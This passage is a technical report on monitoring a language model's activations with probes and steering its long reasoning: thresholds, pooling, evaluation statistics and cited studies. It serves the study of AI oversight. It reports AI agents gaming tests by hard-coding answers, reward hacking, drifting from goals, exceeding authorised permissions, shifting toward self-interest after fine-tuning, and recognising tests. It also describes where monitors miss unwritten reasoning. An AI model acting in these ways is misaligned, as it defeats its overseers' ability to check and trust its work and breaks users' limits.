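# Using an external monitor of a language model's internal state to steer long reasoning: options and evidence

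## What the monitor reads and where it can act

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. Before writing each token, it computes large vectors of numbers and assigns probabilities to possible next tokens. Together, these vectors and probabilities make up its internal state. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. On a hard problem, this can run to thousands of tokens, and over that length the model can drift from the task, standard of reasoning or character it began with. An external monitor is a separate program, with its own parameters, that scores the model's internal state or its text. Steering means using that score to change the model's output while the model is still writing.

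### How a model produces one token

The network is a stack of layers, often several dozen. It first turns each token in the text so far into a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers. Each layer revises these vectors, mixing in information from earlier tokens, and passes them to the next layer. The vector a layer produces at a token is called an activation.

Activations hold much of what the model has worked out about the text. But Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that they are lists of raw numbers, which people can't interpret directly. They are usually translated with a probe, a small classifier that learns from labelled activations to predict a property, such as whether the answer will be harmful.

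After the last layer the model converts the final activation into one number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature, which the operator sets. The program that runs the model then draws one token at random from these probabilities. For example, three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 have probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9% at $T = 1$. Halving the temperature sharpens these to 87%, 12% and 2%, and doubling it flattens them to 51%, 31% and 19%. Temperature can therefore make an unlikely token more or less likely, but it cannot change the order of the candidates. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities are spread, and it is high when the model is uncertain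 about the next token.

The program appends the token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. A chain of thought of 5,000 tokens takes 5,000 such rounds. Ordinary generation does not go back to correct a token, so a wrong equation or a bad plan stays in the input for everything that follows, though the model may later write something that overrides it. A monitor can take a reading in every round, which gives it thousands of readings before the model answers. Early readings can matter most. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) finds that the sentences that commit a reasoning model to agreeing with its user appear roughly 5 to 15% of the way through the reasoning.

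### Internal-state monitors, text monitors and self-checks

A text monitor is an external monitor that reads only what the model writes, including its written reasoning. It is usually a second language model instructed to look for a particular fault. Because it needs no access to the first model's internals, it is the natural comparison for any monitor that does.

Probes cost less to run than language-model monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, notes that having a comparably capable model read every interaction could double the cost of the service. A probe adds very little because the monitored model has already computed the activations. However, a probe may need a substantial labelled dataset, while a language model can often follow a written monitoring instruction with no training examples. *Investigating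 Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes this tradeoff based on experiments at OpenAI.

Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that, in principle, activations contain nothing that the text lacks. A model computes its activations from its input by a fixed procedure, so anyone with the entire input, the model's parameters and unlimited computing power could recompute them. Real text monitors are limited, however, and a probe may use little computation to detect what they miss. The case for reading the internal state depends on that practical advantage, which has to be established by experiment.

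Written reasoning does not always match the outcome. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, tested seven reasoning models on two sets of safety prompts and found that the chain of thought and the final response differed in harmfulness in 3 to 12% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. A monitor that judges the response by the written reasoning will be wrong in these cases. Probes did only partly better on them, catching about 40% at a threshold that also flagged 5% of harmless ones. Models may also be leaving a growing share of their reasoning unwritten. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and gives this as a reason to develop monitors that inspect activations.

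An operator can also ask the model to check its own work. This takes little effort and is sometimes useful, but the model then uses the same parameters to produce the work and to judge it. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) objects that when the model itself decides whether to accept, the surrounding system has no explicit check that can be given a threshold and replayed. An external monitor provides one, since its score for a given input can be stored and examined later. One method that Tillman and Mossing tested has elements of both approaches. It asks the model a yes-or-no question about the passage, then uses a probe to read the resulting activations.

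A reward model is also a separate network, but developers use it mainly in training, where it gives a finished answer a single number that estimates how good people would judge it to be. Because the score comes after the reasoning is complete, it can't steer that reasoning.

### Reading, rule and action

Steering works as a loop. The monitor produces a score, a rule uses the score to choose an action, and the action changes the text that the next score depends on. *When control meets large language models* (2026) compares such loops to the controllers of physical systems. A thermostat is a familiar example.

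Suppose a user asks a model to speed up a slow program and forbids it to hard-code the answers the tests expect. For the first 3,000 tokens, the chain of thought is about the algorithm. Then the model writes that the tests use only five inputs, and starts to list the correct output for each.

The reading comes from a probe that has learned to recognise this sort of cheating and gives each token a score between 0 and 1. The score stays near 0.1 while the model works on the algorithm and climbs as the list takes shape. In the experiments of Chrabąszcz and colleagues, a score taken from one token alone changed by 0.26 on average from each token to the next, far too much for any single value to be reliable. They therefore pooled across tokens, for instance by keeping the strongest value so far in each dimension of the probe's internal vector. In this example, the monitor averages its score over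 the last ten tokens.

The rule might be to act when that average passes a threshold of 0.8. Kramár and colleagues also describe a rule with two thresholds. The system lets everything below the lower one pass, flags everything above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model for a second check. This combination of a monitor and a language model is called a cascade.

Even a good probe can lead to poor decisions about when to raise an alarm. If a rule fires wrongly on 5% of harmless readings, Gao calculates, a harmless task with ten independent occasions for an alarm has a $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%, chance of at least one false alarm. With twenty occasions, the chance is 64%. Neighbouring tokens give similar readings, so the figure for a real run will usually be lower than independence implies. Still, an operator who wants to limit the share of tasks with false alarms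 has to set the threshold using the rate per task, not per reading. In Gao's own test with a small agent, the probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that it scored a random bad attempt above a random good one 92% of the time. Yet at the threshold meant to hold false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt. That number of cases is below the minimum Gao had fixed in advance, so the result is better taken as a warning than as an estimate.

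*LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that intervening in every run often lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems. Intervening only on the 12% of problems that a predictor flagged as likely failures raised accuracy modestly, but 14 correct solutions became wrong because the predictor had flagged them by mistake.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) found reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three capable open models on three agent benchmarks. Reward hacking here means taking shortcuts that satisfy the test without doing the task, including copying a solution from memory against instructions. Goodfire also reports that its probes caught cases that chain-of-thought monitors missed. The company sells interpretability tools, so independent replication would be useful.

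### Five kinds of action

Once the score in the example passes 0.8, the operator's simplest options are to halt the run or to escalate it to a person or a monitor that uses more compute. Goodfire lists pausing runs among the uses of its probes.

A second option is to let the run continue but change the probabilities of the next token. The controller can lower the probability of tokens that would continue the list of outputs, or it can change the temperature. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) tests a controller that adjusts the temperature after every token, based on how repetitive and how surprising the last 32 tokens were.

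The controller can also edit the reasoning text. It can delete the text back to an earlier point and let the model write the passage again. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026) does this when its monitor raises an alarm, and changes the sampling settings for the new attempt. The controller can also insert text. In *NeuReasoner* (2026), small networks run alongside the model and insert a special token when they detect signs of failure. The model has learned to follow this token with a diagnosis and a correction. In some cases, the networks insert a sentence saying that the thinking is finished.

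Activation steering works inside the model, changing the vectors as the model computes them. *CausalDetox* (2026) distinguishes earlier methods of this kind from those in which a small discriminator adjusts token probabilities. Methods such as Inference-Time Intervention add a fixed offset to selected activations to make answers more truthful. In the example, the program would subtract the direction associated with gaming a test.

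Finally, developers can collect the monitor's scores from many runs and train the model to produce fewer runs that score badly. This training happens between runs, so it is not strictly steering, though it uses the same monitor readings.

| Action | What it changes | When it acts | Access it needs besides the reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or escalate | Whether the run continues, and who or what examines it | At any point in the run, or before the first token | Power to halt the run or hold back its output |
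| Reweight tokens | Next-token probabilities, through the temperature or through single tokens | At each token, before the draw | Control of the sampling step; the logits, to reweight single tokens |
| Stop, redirect or resample a step | The written reasoning that later tokens build on | At an alarm or at the end of a reasoning step | Power to cut or add to the chain of thought and resume from there |
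| Alter activations | The vectors at one or more layers | During the computation of a token | Write access to the layers of the running model |
| Train on the score | The model's parameters, and so all its later runs | Between runs, usually before release | The parameters and the training process |

The same reading can be used for interventions in several rows of the table. *Sycophantic Anchors* proposes three responses to the same probe: flag the answer, regenerate it from the suspect sentence onward with a changed prompt, or suppress the sycophantic tendency in the activations, with a strength that increases with the predicted commitment.

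### Who can read the internal state

Reading activations requires running the model or having the cooperation of the company that runs it. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open model, because its parameters can be downloaded. Customers of a closed model receive text and may also receive probabilities for a few of the most likely tokens, which allow a rough estimate of entropy, but the activations stay on the provider's machines. A text monitor doesn't need activations, so it can work with a closed model as long as the provider shows the reasoning.

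Outside researchers mostly experiment on open models, many of them small. Gao's agent, for example, ran on a model with 7 billion parameters. Most public information about probes on large commercial models comes from the companies that built the models. Kramár and colleagues say their findings informed the probes now used in Google's Gemini, but their tests covered only user prompts, not the model's reasoning or answers.

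Providers have begun to cooperate with outsiders, but on the providers' terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, names four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's role comes closest to monitoring the internal state. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Goodfire is due to get "deep access" to OpenAI's internal models and use its own platform to monitor training runs, though nobody has explained what "deep access" means. The magazine, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, adds that the company can withhold information from Apollo Research for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical infeasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the four choices but argues that the arrangement provides less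 than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

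## What counts as drift and as lost capability

An operator monitoring a model's internal state has to decide what the monitor should catch and how much capability to give up for it. Researchers use "drift" for four different things: errors that accumulate in a chain of reasoning, departure from the assigned goal, departure from the model's usual character during a conversation, and a lasting change of disposition after further training. The first three develop within a run, so a monitor that detects them in time can help correct them before it ends. The change of disposition is stored in the model's parameters, so steering may suppress its effects during a run, but only more training can remove it.

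### Errors that accumulate

Suppose a model is adding up a long list of expenses and misreads one amount. Every later subtotal is wrong, even if the model adds perfectly from then on. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes the same fault in agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks. A faulty table or a mistaken assumption can lead to a result that is internally consistent but wrong.

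Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from a simple model of this. If a language model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others, and never corrects a mistake, it completes $t$ steps without error with probability $p^t$. The number of steps at which its chance of success falls to $s$ is

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

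If the model is 99% accurate at each step, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing about 693. A steering method that lowered accuracy per step from 99.9% to 99.8% would therefore halve the number of steps the model could complete at those odds, but would barely change its score on a test of short problems.

Real models' error rates change over the course of a task. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model answering without written reasoning, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50% within 15 turns. When the researchers rewrote the history to include more wrong totals, models made more new mistakes. Larger models did this too, but models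 that reasoned before answering mostly did not. This gives an operator some reason to delete a faulty step instead of only flagging it, at least for models that don't reason first.

*Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification* (2026) gives a theoretical upper bound on the final error. The bound is a product of factors, one per step, each measuring how much that step can magnify a small change in its input. If the factors stay above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. The supporting experiment used a shortest-path algorithm, which is much more structured than open-ended reasoning.

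More reasoning does not reliably fix accumulating errors. In *Through the Valley* (2025), most of the small models wrote much longer answers and got more arithmetic wrong after training on 8,000 examples of long reasoning. Performance gradually recovered with more training examples.

Errors also tend to be less consistent in long runs. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to several reasoning models at least 30 times and split the error into bias (the same wrong answer each time) and variance (answers that change between attempts). The share due to variance rose with the length of reasoning, including when they compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. After an alarm, a second attempt may well fix an error that comes from variance, but it will probably repeat one that comes from bias.

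### Departure from the assigned goal

*Technical Report* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) defines goal drift as an agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. For example, a coding agent allowed to change only certain files might keep to them at first but later edit other directories. In the paper's simulation, an agent manages a share portfolio with a goal such as minimising carbon emissions, while emails and news articles press it to maximise profit. The main score compares its investments with those in a run without this pressure. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into shares that fit its goal in the run without pressure, and 60% in the run with pressure, the drift is 0.2.

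All four models drifted to some degree. Scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the models had a plain instruction to maximise profit but faced pressure to lower emissions. A more forceful instruction reduced drift sharply. The agents had more trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal before returning to their original one. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps on the temporary goal, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to its original goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. Arike and colleagues suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, because filling the same length of context with meaningless text produced much less drift. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

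In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and found almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. But when these models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction or failed to recover fully. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted drift across the settings. A monitor that compares each step only with the recent history of the run could also miss drift that has already happened, so it needs a record of the original goal.

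A model can drift from its instructions without producing harmful output. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) told GPT-5 mini to save time by skipping a repeated login check, then placed comments in the code in favor of better security. By the ninth of 12 tasks, the model was breaking the instruction in all ten runs. A probe for harmful code might have missed this drift, since the model was disobeying in order to be more careful.

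Evidence from ordinary long tasks is more reassuring. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) followed agents as they built browser games, typically over 600 to 1,650 model calls depending on the model and the size of the task. A language model reviewed samples from each quarter of the run and judged that 96 to 100% of operations still served the goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell to 91.4% in the last quarter, but adherence to the goal stayed at 100%. Most of the unplanned work came from changes approved along the way, so a monitor that flagged every departure from the first plan would have interrupted useful work. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reports that the field still has no standard criterion for telling such adaptation from drift.

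An agent can also keep to the goal while exceeding its permissions. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that searches a manager's mailbox for extra material while drafting a follow-up email. They built 648 tasks, each with an authorised route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Models that completed at least 90% of the tasks exceeded their permissions in 43 to 61% of runs, although on 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded within the permissions. Because the shortcuts were included deliberately, these rates don't show how often agents exceed their permissions in normal use.

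Average scores can hide rare breakdowns. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes Vending-Bench, a test in which agents run a simulated vending-machine business for more than 20 million tokens. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes falls into a loop from which it rarely recovers. These failures have no clear link to the agent's context window filling up. A monitor might be most useful in such cases, but an evaluation would need many runs to include enough of them.

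### Changes of character and disposition

A model can depart from its character without any change of task. It might begin a conversation as a matter-of-fact assistant and, after hours of intimate messages, speak as the user's devoted companion. Researchers track such changes along a direction in the model's activations called the Assistant Axis (see the section on changing activations).

Disposition means a model's stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting human correction. For example, a company might train a model further on flawed medical advice and find that it has also become more inclined to acquire resources for itself. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, deliberately produced this effect in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before answering, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has no separate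 reasoning phase.

Kaplan trained versions of each model on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying only the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He compared each version with one trained entirely on correct answers, to separate the effect of harmful content from that of further training. One test used 30 questions about self-interest, each in six wordings, to check whether the model would decline resources or influence it didn't need. Two other tests covered acceptance of human oversight and refusal of harmful requests. A separate language model classified the replies. Kaplan also measured each model's internal state along directions associated with traits such as power-seeking.

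These are the main results for Qwen. Drift is the percentage-point change in how often the model gave the aligned answer on self-interest.

| Harmful share of training answers | Drift, reasoning on | Drift, reasoning off | Harmful medical answers, reasoning on | Harmful medical answers, reasoning off | Internal power-seeking reading, as share of full shift |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | 0% | 8% | 20% |
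| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | 0% | 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | 2% | 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | 4% | 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | 7% | 54% | 100% |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice when reasoning was on, but drifted by 30 points when reasoning was off. Llama behaved much as Qwen did with reasoning off, drifting by 19 points at 75% harmful answers and 31 points at 100%.

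A small amount of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate experiment at 75%, drift fell from 21 points with no reasoning to 5 points with at most 256 tokens of reasoning, even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it finished. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence left about 15 points of drift, compared with 23 when the model answered directly. This last comparison was exploratory and is less certain.

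Kaplan considers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the model's earlier safety training. A third possibility is that reasoning brings all versions so close to a perfect score that their scores can't differ much, but this can't explain a 30-point gap.

The finding weakens any safety test that checks only answers. A model can pass with reasoning on and fail when an operator shortens or disables the reasoning to save money. Reading the chain of thought would not have helped much here, because the reasoning was about as well aligned as the answers. The internal readings did reveal the change, but they also responded to harmless training. Training on correct advice alone moved the power-seeking reading about twice as far as the additional shift caused by harmful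 content. It did not make the model behave in a more self-interested way, so an operator who treated that movement as an alarm would have rejected a harmless model.

Kaplan took the internal readings with reasoning off, so these readings measure what the model learned and do not predict its answer after reasoning. A tester without internal access can recover much of this information by turning reasoning off and asking the questions again. The evidence comes from two small models, and most versions had only one training run. The main experiments with reasoning on also discarded replies that ran out of tokens, which may have hidden some drift.

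### Measuring the cost of a monitor

A monitor that halted every run would prevent all harmful output but make the model useless. An evaluation must therefore measure both harmful output and capability, with and without the monitor.

| Measure | Definition | Common way to misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-output rate | Share of runs with harmful text or actions | Counting unfinished runs as evidence of safety |
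| Refusals of harmless requests | Share of harmless requests that the model refuses or the system blocks | Testing only requests that look nothing like harmful ones |
| Task accuracy | Share of all tasks completed correctly | Leaving halted runs out of the total |
| Tokens used | All tokens generated or read for a task, including abandoned attempts and a second model's checks | Counting only the final attempt |
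| Delay | Time from the request to a usable answer | Reporting an average that hides a few very long waits |

Cao and colleagues show why boundary crossings and task completion should be measured together. Llama 4 Maverick crossed an authorisation boundary in 2.9% of runs, the lowest rate of the 13 models, but completed 26.9% of tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92.3% and crossed a boundary in 57.1% of runs. A better single comparison is the share of runs that succeed without crossing a boundary, which was 25.1% for Maverick and 39.9% for Claude. Ministral-3-14B had the highest share, 62.7%, although it completed fewer tasks than Claude.

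Unfinished runs need to be counted separately, because scoring only completed answers can miss a loss of capability. When Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in the prompt of the unmodified Qwen, the model's self-interest score barely changed, but it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 test questions. This happened on none of the questions when the exchanges contained correct advice.

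Keeping an agent on its goal does not guarantee good work either. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Kimi K3 stayed on task in 96.1% of sampled operations, yet players liked its games much less than those of the two OpenAI models. Kimi K3 had relied mostly on checks that never ran the game on screen. Evaluations should not credit a goal-drift monitor with better work unless they measure quality directly.

### How much loss can go unseen

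Developers of steering methods often claim that their method causes no loss of capability. Suppose a model solves 90% of 1,000 problems without a monitor. The standard error, or typical size of the chance error, for one run is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{1000}} \approx 0.0095$$

or 0.95 percentage points. For the difference between two independent runs, it is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, about 1.34 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the range that should contain 95% of chance differences: about 2.6 points either way. If accuracy falls from 90% to 88% with the monitor on, an analysis that treats the runs as independent can't distinguish the loss from chance.

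Testing the same problems in both conditions can give a clearer answer. Suppose 870 problems come out right both times, 90 come out wrong both times, 30 are right only without the monitor and 10 are right only with it. Accuracy has still fallen by 2 points, but only the 40 problems that changed bear on the difference. If $b$ is the number of problems lost, $c$ the number gained and $n$ the total, the standard error is

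$$\frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

The standard error here is about 0.63 points, which gives a 95% interval for the loss of roughly 0.8 to 3.2 points. The same fall in accuracy is now clearly distinguishable from zero.

Pairing helps when the same problems tend to be easy or hard in both conditions, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) explains. Random sampling weakens this agreement, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next even without a monitor. Researchers can reduce that noise by running each problem several times and averaging the results. In an example with 164 problems, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) puts the standard error at about 4 points with pairing alone and 1 to 2 points with both pairing and averaging. The repeated attempts do not count as new problems. Kaplan handles a similar difficulty by treating each question, with all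 six of its wordings, as one unit when calculating intervals.

Even a paired test can't prove that a loss is exactly zero, but it can estimate an upper limit. If the monitor turns 12 right answers wrong and 8 wrong answers right in a test of 1,000 problems, the measured loss is 0.4 percentage points, and the upper end of a 90% interval is about 1.1. The operator can then decide whether a loss of 1.1 points would be acceptable. A result of "no significant difference" isn't enough to decide this, because a small test may miss a serious loss.

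### Choosing settings on separate data

A monitor has many adjustable settings, including its threshold, the layer it reads and the strength of its intervention. If developers try many combinations and report the best score on the problems they used to choose it, that score partly reflects luck. Suppose 20 combinations all have a true accuracy of 90%. If their chance errors on 1,000 problems were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 91.8% on average. Testing every combination on the same problems makes the errors more alike, which reduces the exaggeration but does not remove it.

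In Kaplan's pilot, for example, which covered seven dimensions of behaviour, self-interest showed one of the clearest effects, a fall of about 18 points. He therefore chose it for the main study, where it fell by 12 points on newly written questions. The pilot was small and its interval included the later result, so chance alone could explain the difference, but some shrinkage is normal when researchers pick out a large effect and measure it again.

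Developers should train a monitor's probe on one set of tasks, choose the threshold and other settings on a second, and report results on a third that they have not used for any decision. They should keep all the data from each task in one set, because a probe trained on part of a run will score better on the rest of that run than on a new task.

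## How a probe reads the internal state, and how well

A probe turns an activation into one score. Whether that score is worth acting on depends on the examples the developer trained the probe on, the layer the probe reads and how it combines readings from different tokens.

### Building a probe

To build a probe for the earlier example, in which a model hard-codes the answers its tests expect, a developer collects coding runs with and without this cheating and labels each one. The developer then passes the finished text of every run through the model again and stores the activations. Each activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so this second pass reproduces what the model computed while writing. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, collect activations this way at nine points, from just before the reasoning starts to the first token after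 it ends.

The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ holds one weight for each number in it, and $b$ is a constant. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum $w \cdot h + b$, which can take any value, to the range from 0 to 1, so −2 becomes 0.12, 0 becomes 0.5 and 2 becomes 0.88. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to minimise the average penalty. The penalty is $-\log p$ for a cheating example and $-\log(1-p)$ for an honest one, so it is much larger for a confident mistake than for a hesitant one.

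An activation has thousands of numbers, but the developer may have only a few hundred runs. Many choices of $w$ will then separate the training examples perfectly, including some that rely on chance patterns in the sample. Developers usually penalise large weights to reduce this problem.

The choice of layer matters most near the bottom of the network. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained a separate harmfulness probe on each layer of a 32-layer model. The AUROC was 0.62 at the first layer, passed 0.87 by the sixth and reached 0.95 by the twelfth, then stayed between about 0.91 and 0.95 for most of the remaining layers. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) chose a layer a little under halfway through each of three models before comparing depths. When they later tested ten depths, the AUROC at that layer, averaged over three concepts, was within 0.004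 of the best. In their main experiments, Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoided choosing a single layer. They read every second layer from a point in the lower or middle part of the network upwards and gave each a learned weight. These probes have 46 to 86 million parameters, which is small compared with the models' 4 to 32 billion.

### Combining scores from many tokens

A probe gives each token its own score, but the operator has to make one decision about a run or a passage. If $s_j$ is the value of $w \cdot h + b$ at token $j$, the common ways to combine $n$ tokens are:

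$$\text{mean} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j, \qquad \text{maximum} = \max_j s_j, \qquad \text{windowed maximum} = \max_t \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=t-k+1}^{t} s_j$$

The windowed maximum averages the score over every stretch of $k$ consecutive tokens and keeps the highest average. For example, an alarm that goes off as soon as the average over the last ten tokens passes a threshold uses this rule with $k = 10$.

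Suppose a cheating passage takes up 200 tokens that score 6 each, while all other tokens score −4. In a run of 300 tokens, the mean is 2.67 (0.94 after applying $\sigma$). In a run of 30,000 tokens, the mean is −3.93 (0.02), and the monitor misses the passage. The maximum is 6 (0.998) in both runs, but a single stray token scoring 6 in an honest run would produce the same maximum. With a window of ten tokens, the stray token raises the average only to −3 (0.05), while the cheating passage still averages 6 (0.998).

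Using the mean or the maximum made little difference on chains of thought of moderate length. In tests by Chrabąszcz and colleagues, the AUROC for harmful responses averaged 0.925 with the maximum and 0.913 with the mean, but only 0.72 when the probe used the last token alone. Their earlier abstract, based on four models, had reported that the mean performed hardly better than guessing. The newer result covers more models, but the reversal suggests that rankings of pooling methods depend heavily on the details of an experiment.

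### The difference in means

Developers can also find a direction without fitting a classifier. They average the activations of the cheating runs and the honest runs separately, then subtract one average from the other. Projecting a new activation onto this difference in means gives a score, just as projecting it onto $w$ does.

The difference in means and logistic regression can give very different directions. Suppose two dimensions of the activation carry information about cheating. In dimension A, the average for cheating runs is 2 units higher than for honest runs, but values within each group have a standard deviation of 4. In dimension B, the gap is 1 unit and the standard deviation is 0.5. The difference in means points mostly along A, because it ignores the spread. A well-trained logistic regression puts nearly all its weight on B, where the groups overlap less. If the values in each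 group are independent and normally distributed, the AUROC is 0.67 for the difference in means and 0.93 for the best probe direction.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also notes, in general terms, that a logistic regression can use the whole distribution of examples, whereas the difference in means uses only the centres of the two groups. The two methods sometimes find nearly the same direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared their directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty in the Qwen model, where the two groups of examples overlapped more, it was 0.80.

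### Readers that produce features or sentences

A probe detects only what its developer trained it to detect. Other tools give a more open-ended reading. One is the sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very large learned set. A person then interprets each feature, often by looking at the texts that activate it most.

A natural language autoencoder describes the activation in sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues build one from two further copies of the model. The first copy writes an explanation of an activation, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original, which pushes the explanations to carry more information.

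In one test, auditors had to find the hidden motivation that researchers had trained into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with these explanations and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. On 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, the method also found signs that Claude recognised it was taking a test, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

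However, the training rewards text that allows a good reconstruction, and such text can be false. Anthropic reports that explanations sometimes mention phrases that don't appear in the input, and that claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check than claims about the input. The method also uses hundreds of tokens for each activation. At 300 tokens each, explaining every token in a 5,000-token chain of thought would take 1.5 million tokens. The method is better suited to examining a few tokens after a probe that needs less compute has raised an alarm.

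### Predicting harm and mistakes

Chrabąszcz and colleagues ran the broadest test on long reasoning, using seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They gave the models prompts from safety datasets and used a separate classifier, WildGuard, to label the final responses as harmful or harmless. The probes predicted these labels from the activations of the prompt and the chain of thought, before the response began. Pooled probes trained on examples from the same model's runs scored between 0.93 and 0.97. Three language models that read the chain of thought to predict the same labels scored between 0.66 and 0.88.

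This is a large gap, but the comparison favours the probes. They had access to the activations of the user's prompt, while the language models were given only the chain of thought. The probes were also trained on WildGuard's labels, so they could pick up that classifier's tendencies. Some of those labels are questionable. In one example, a model's reasoning contained a plan to suggest harmless prank calls, and its response proposed pretending to be a stranded hiker in need of help. WildGuard labelled the reasoning safe and the response harmful, so this is one of the mismatches counted in the study's 3 to 12% figure.

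Chrabąszcz and colleagues also tested whether the way the score changes over time adds information beyond its final value. They trained a second classifier on features such as the largest fall from a peak, the share of tokens above 0.7 and how often the score crossed its own average. These features helped most where the original probe did badly. They tested 112 combinations of four training datasets, four test datasets and seven models. In the 34 where the probe's performance was below 0.70, the features added 0.22 on average.

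Reversing the probe's scores may be enough to get some of this improvement. On the Aegis safety dataset, the probe for one Gemma model scored 0.31, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. It usually ranked harmless cases above harmful ones, so reversing its scores would have given 0.69. The second classifier reached 0.80 without examples from Aegis and 0.93 with them. On the probe's home dataset, the features added at most 0.02 for the Llama and Qwen models.

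Mathematical errors were harder to predict. The same kind of probe scored 0.66 to 0.76 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 0.31 to 0.76 on GSM8K. For the five Llama and Qwen models, a classifier trained on the score paths from one of these datasets brought no gain on the other. A text monitor also did poorly. When Qwen3-8B was used to predict from the reasoning whether the answer would be right, it had a balanced accuracy of 52 to 58%, where 50% is guessing.

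Predictions of mathematical error were nearly as good after the first 5% of the reasoning as at the end, while predictions of harm improved as the reasoning went on. An error score available this early would leave time to intervene, but it may measure the problem's difficulty, since the model has written little that could contain a mistake. An operator could use it to decide how much effort to spend on a problem, but it would not identify the step that needs correcting. The section on stopping, redirecting or resampling a step returns to probes that judge whether an answer reached during the reasoning is correct.

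### Decisions before any reasoning

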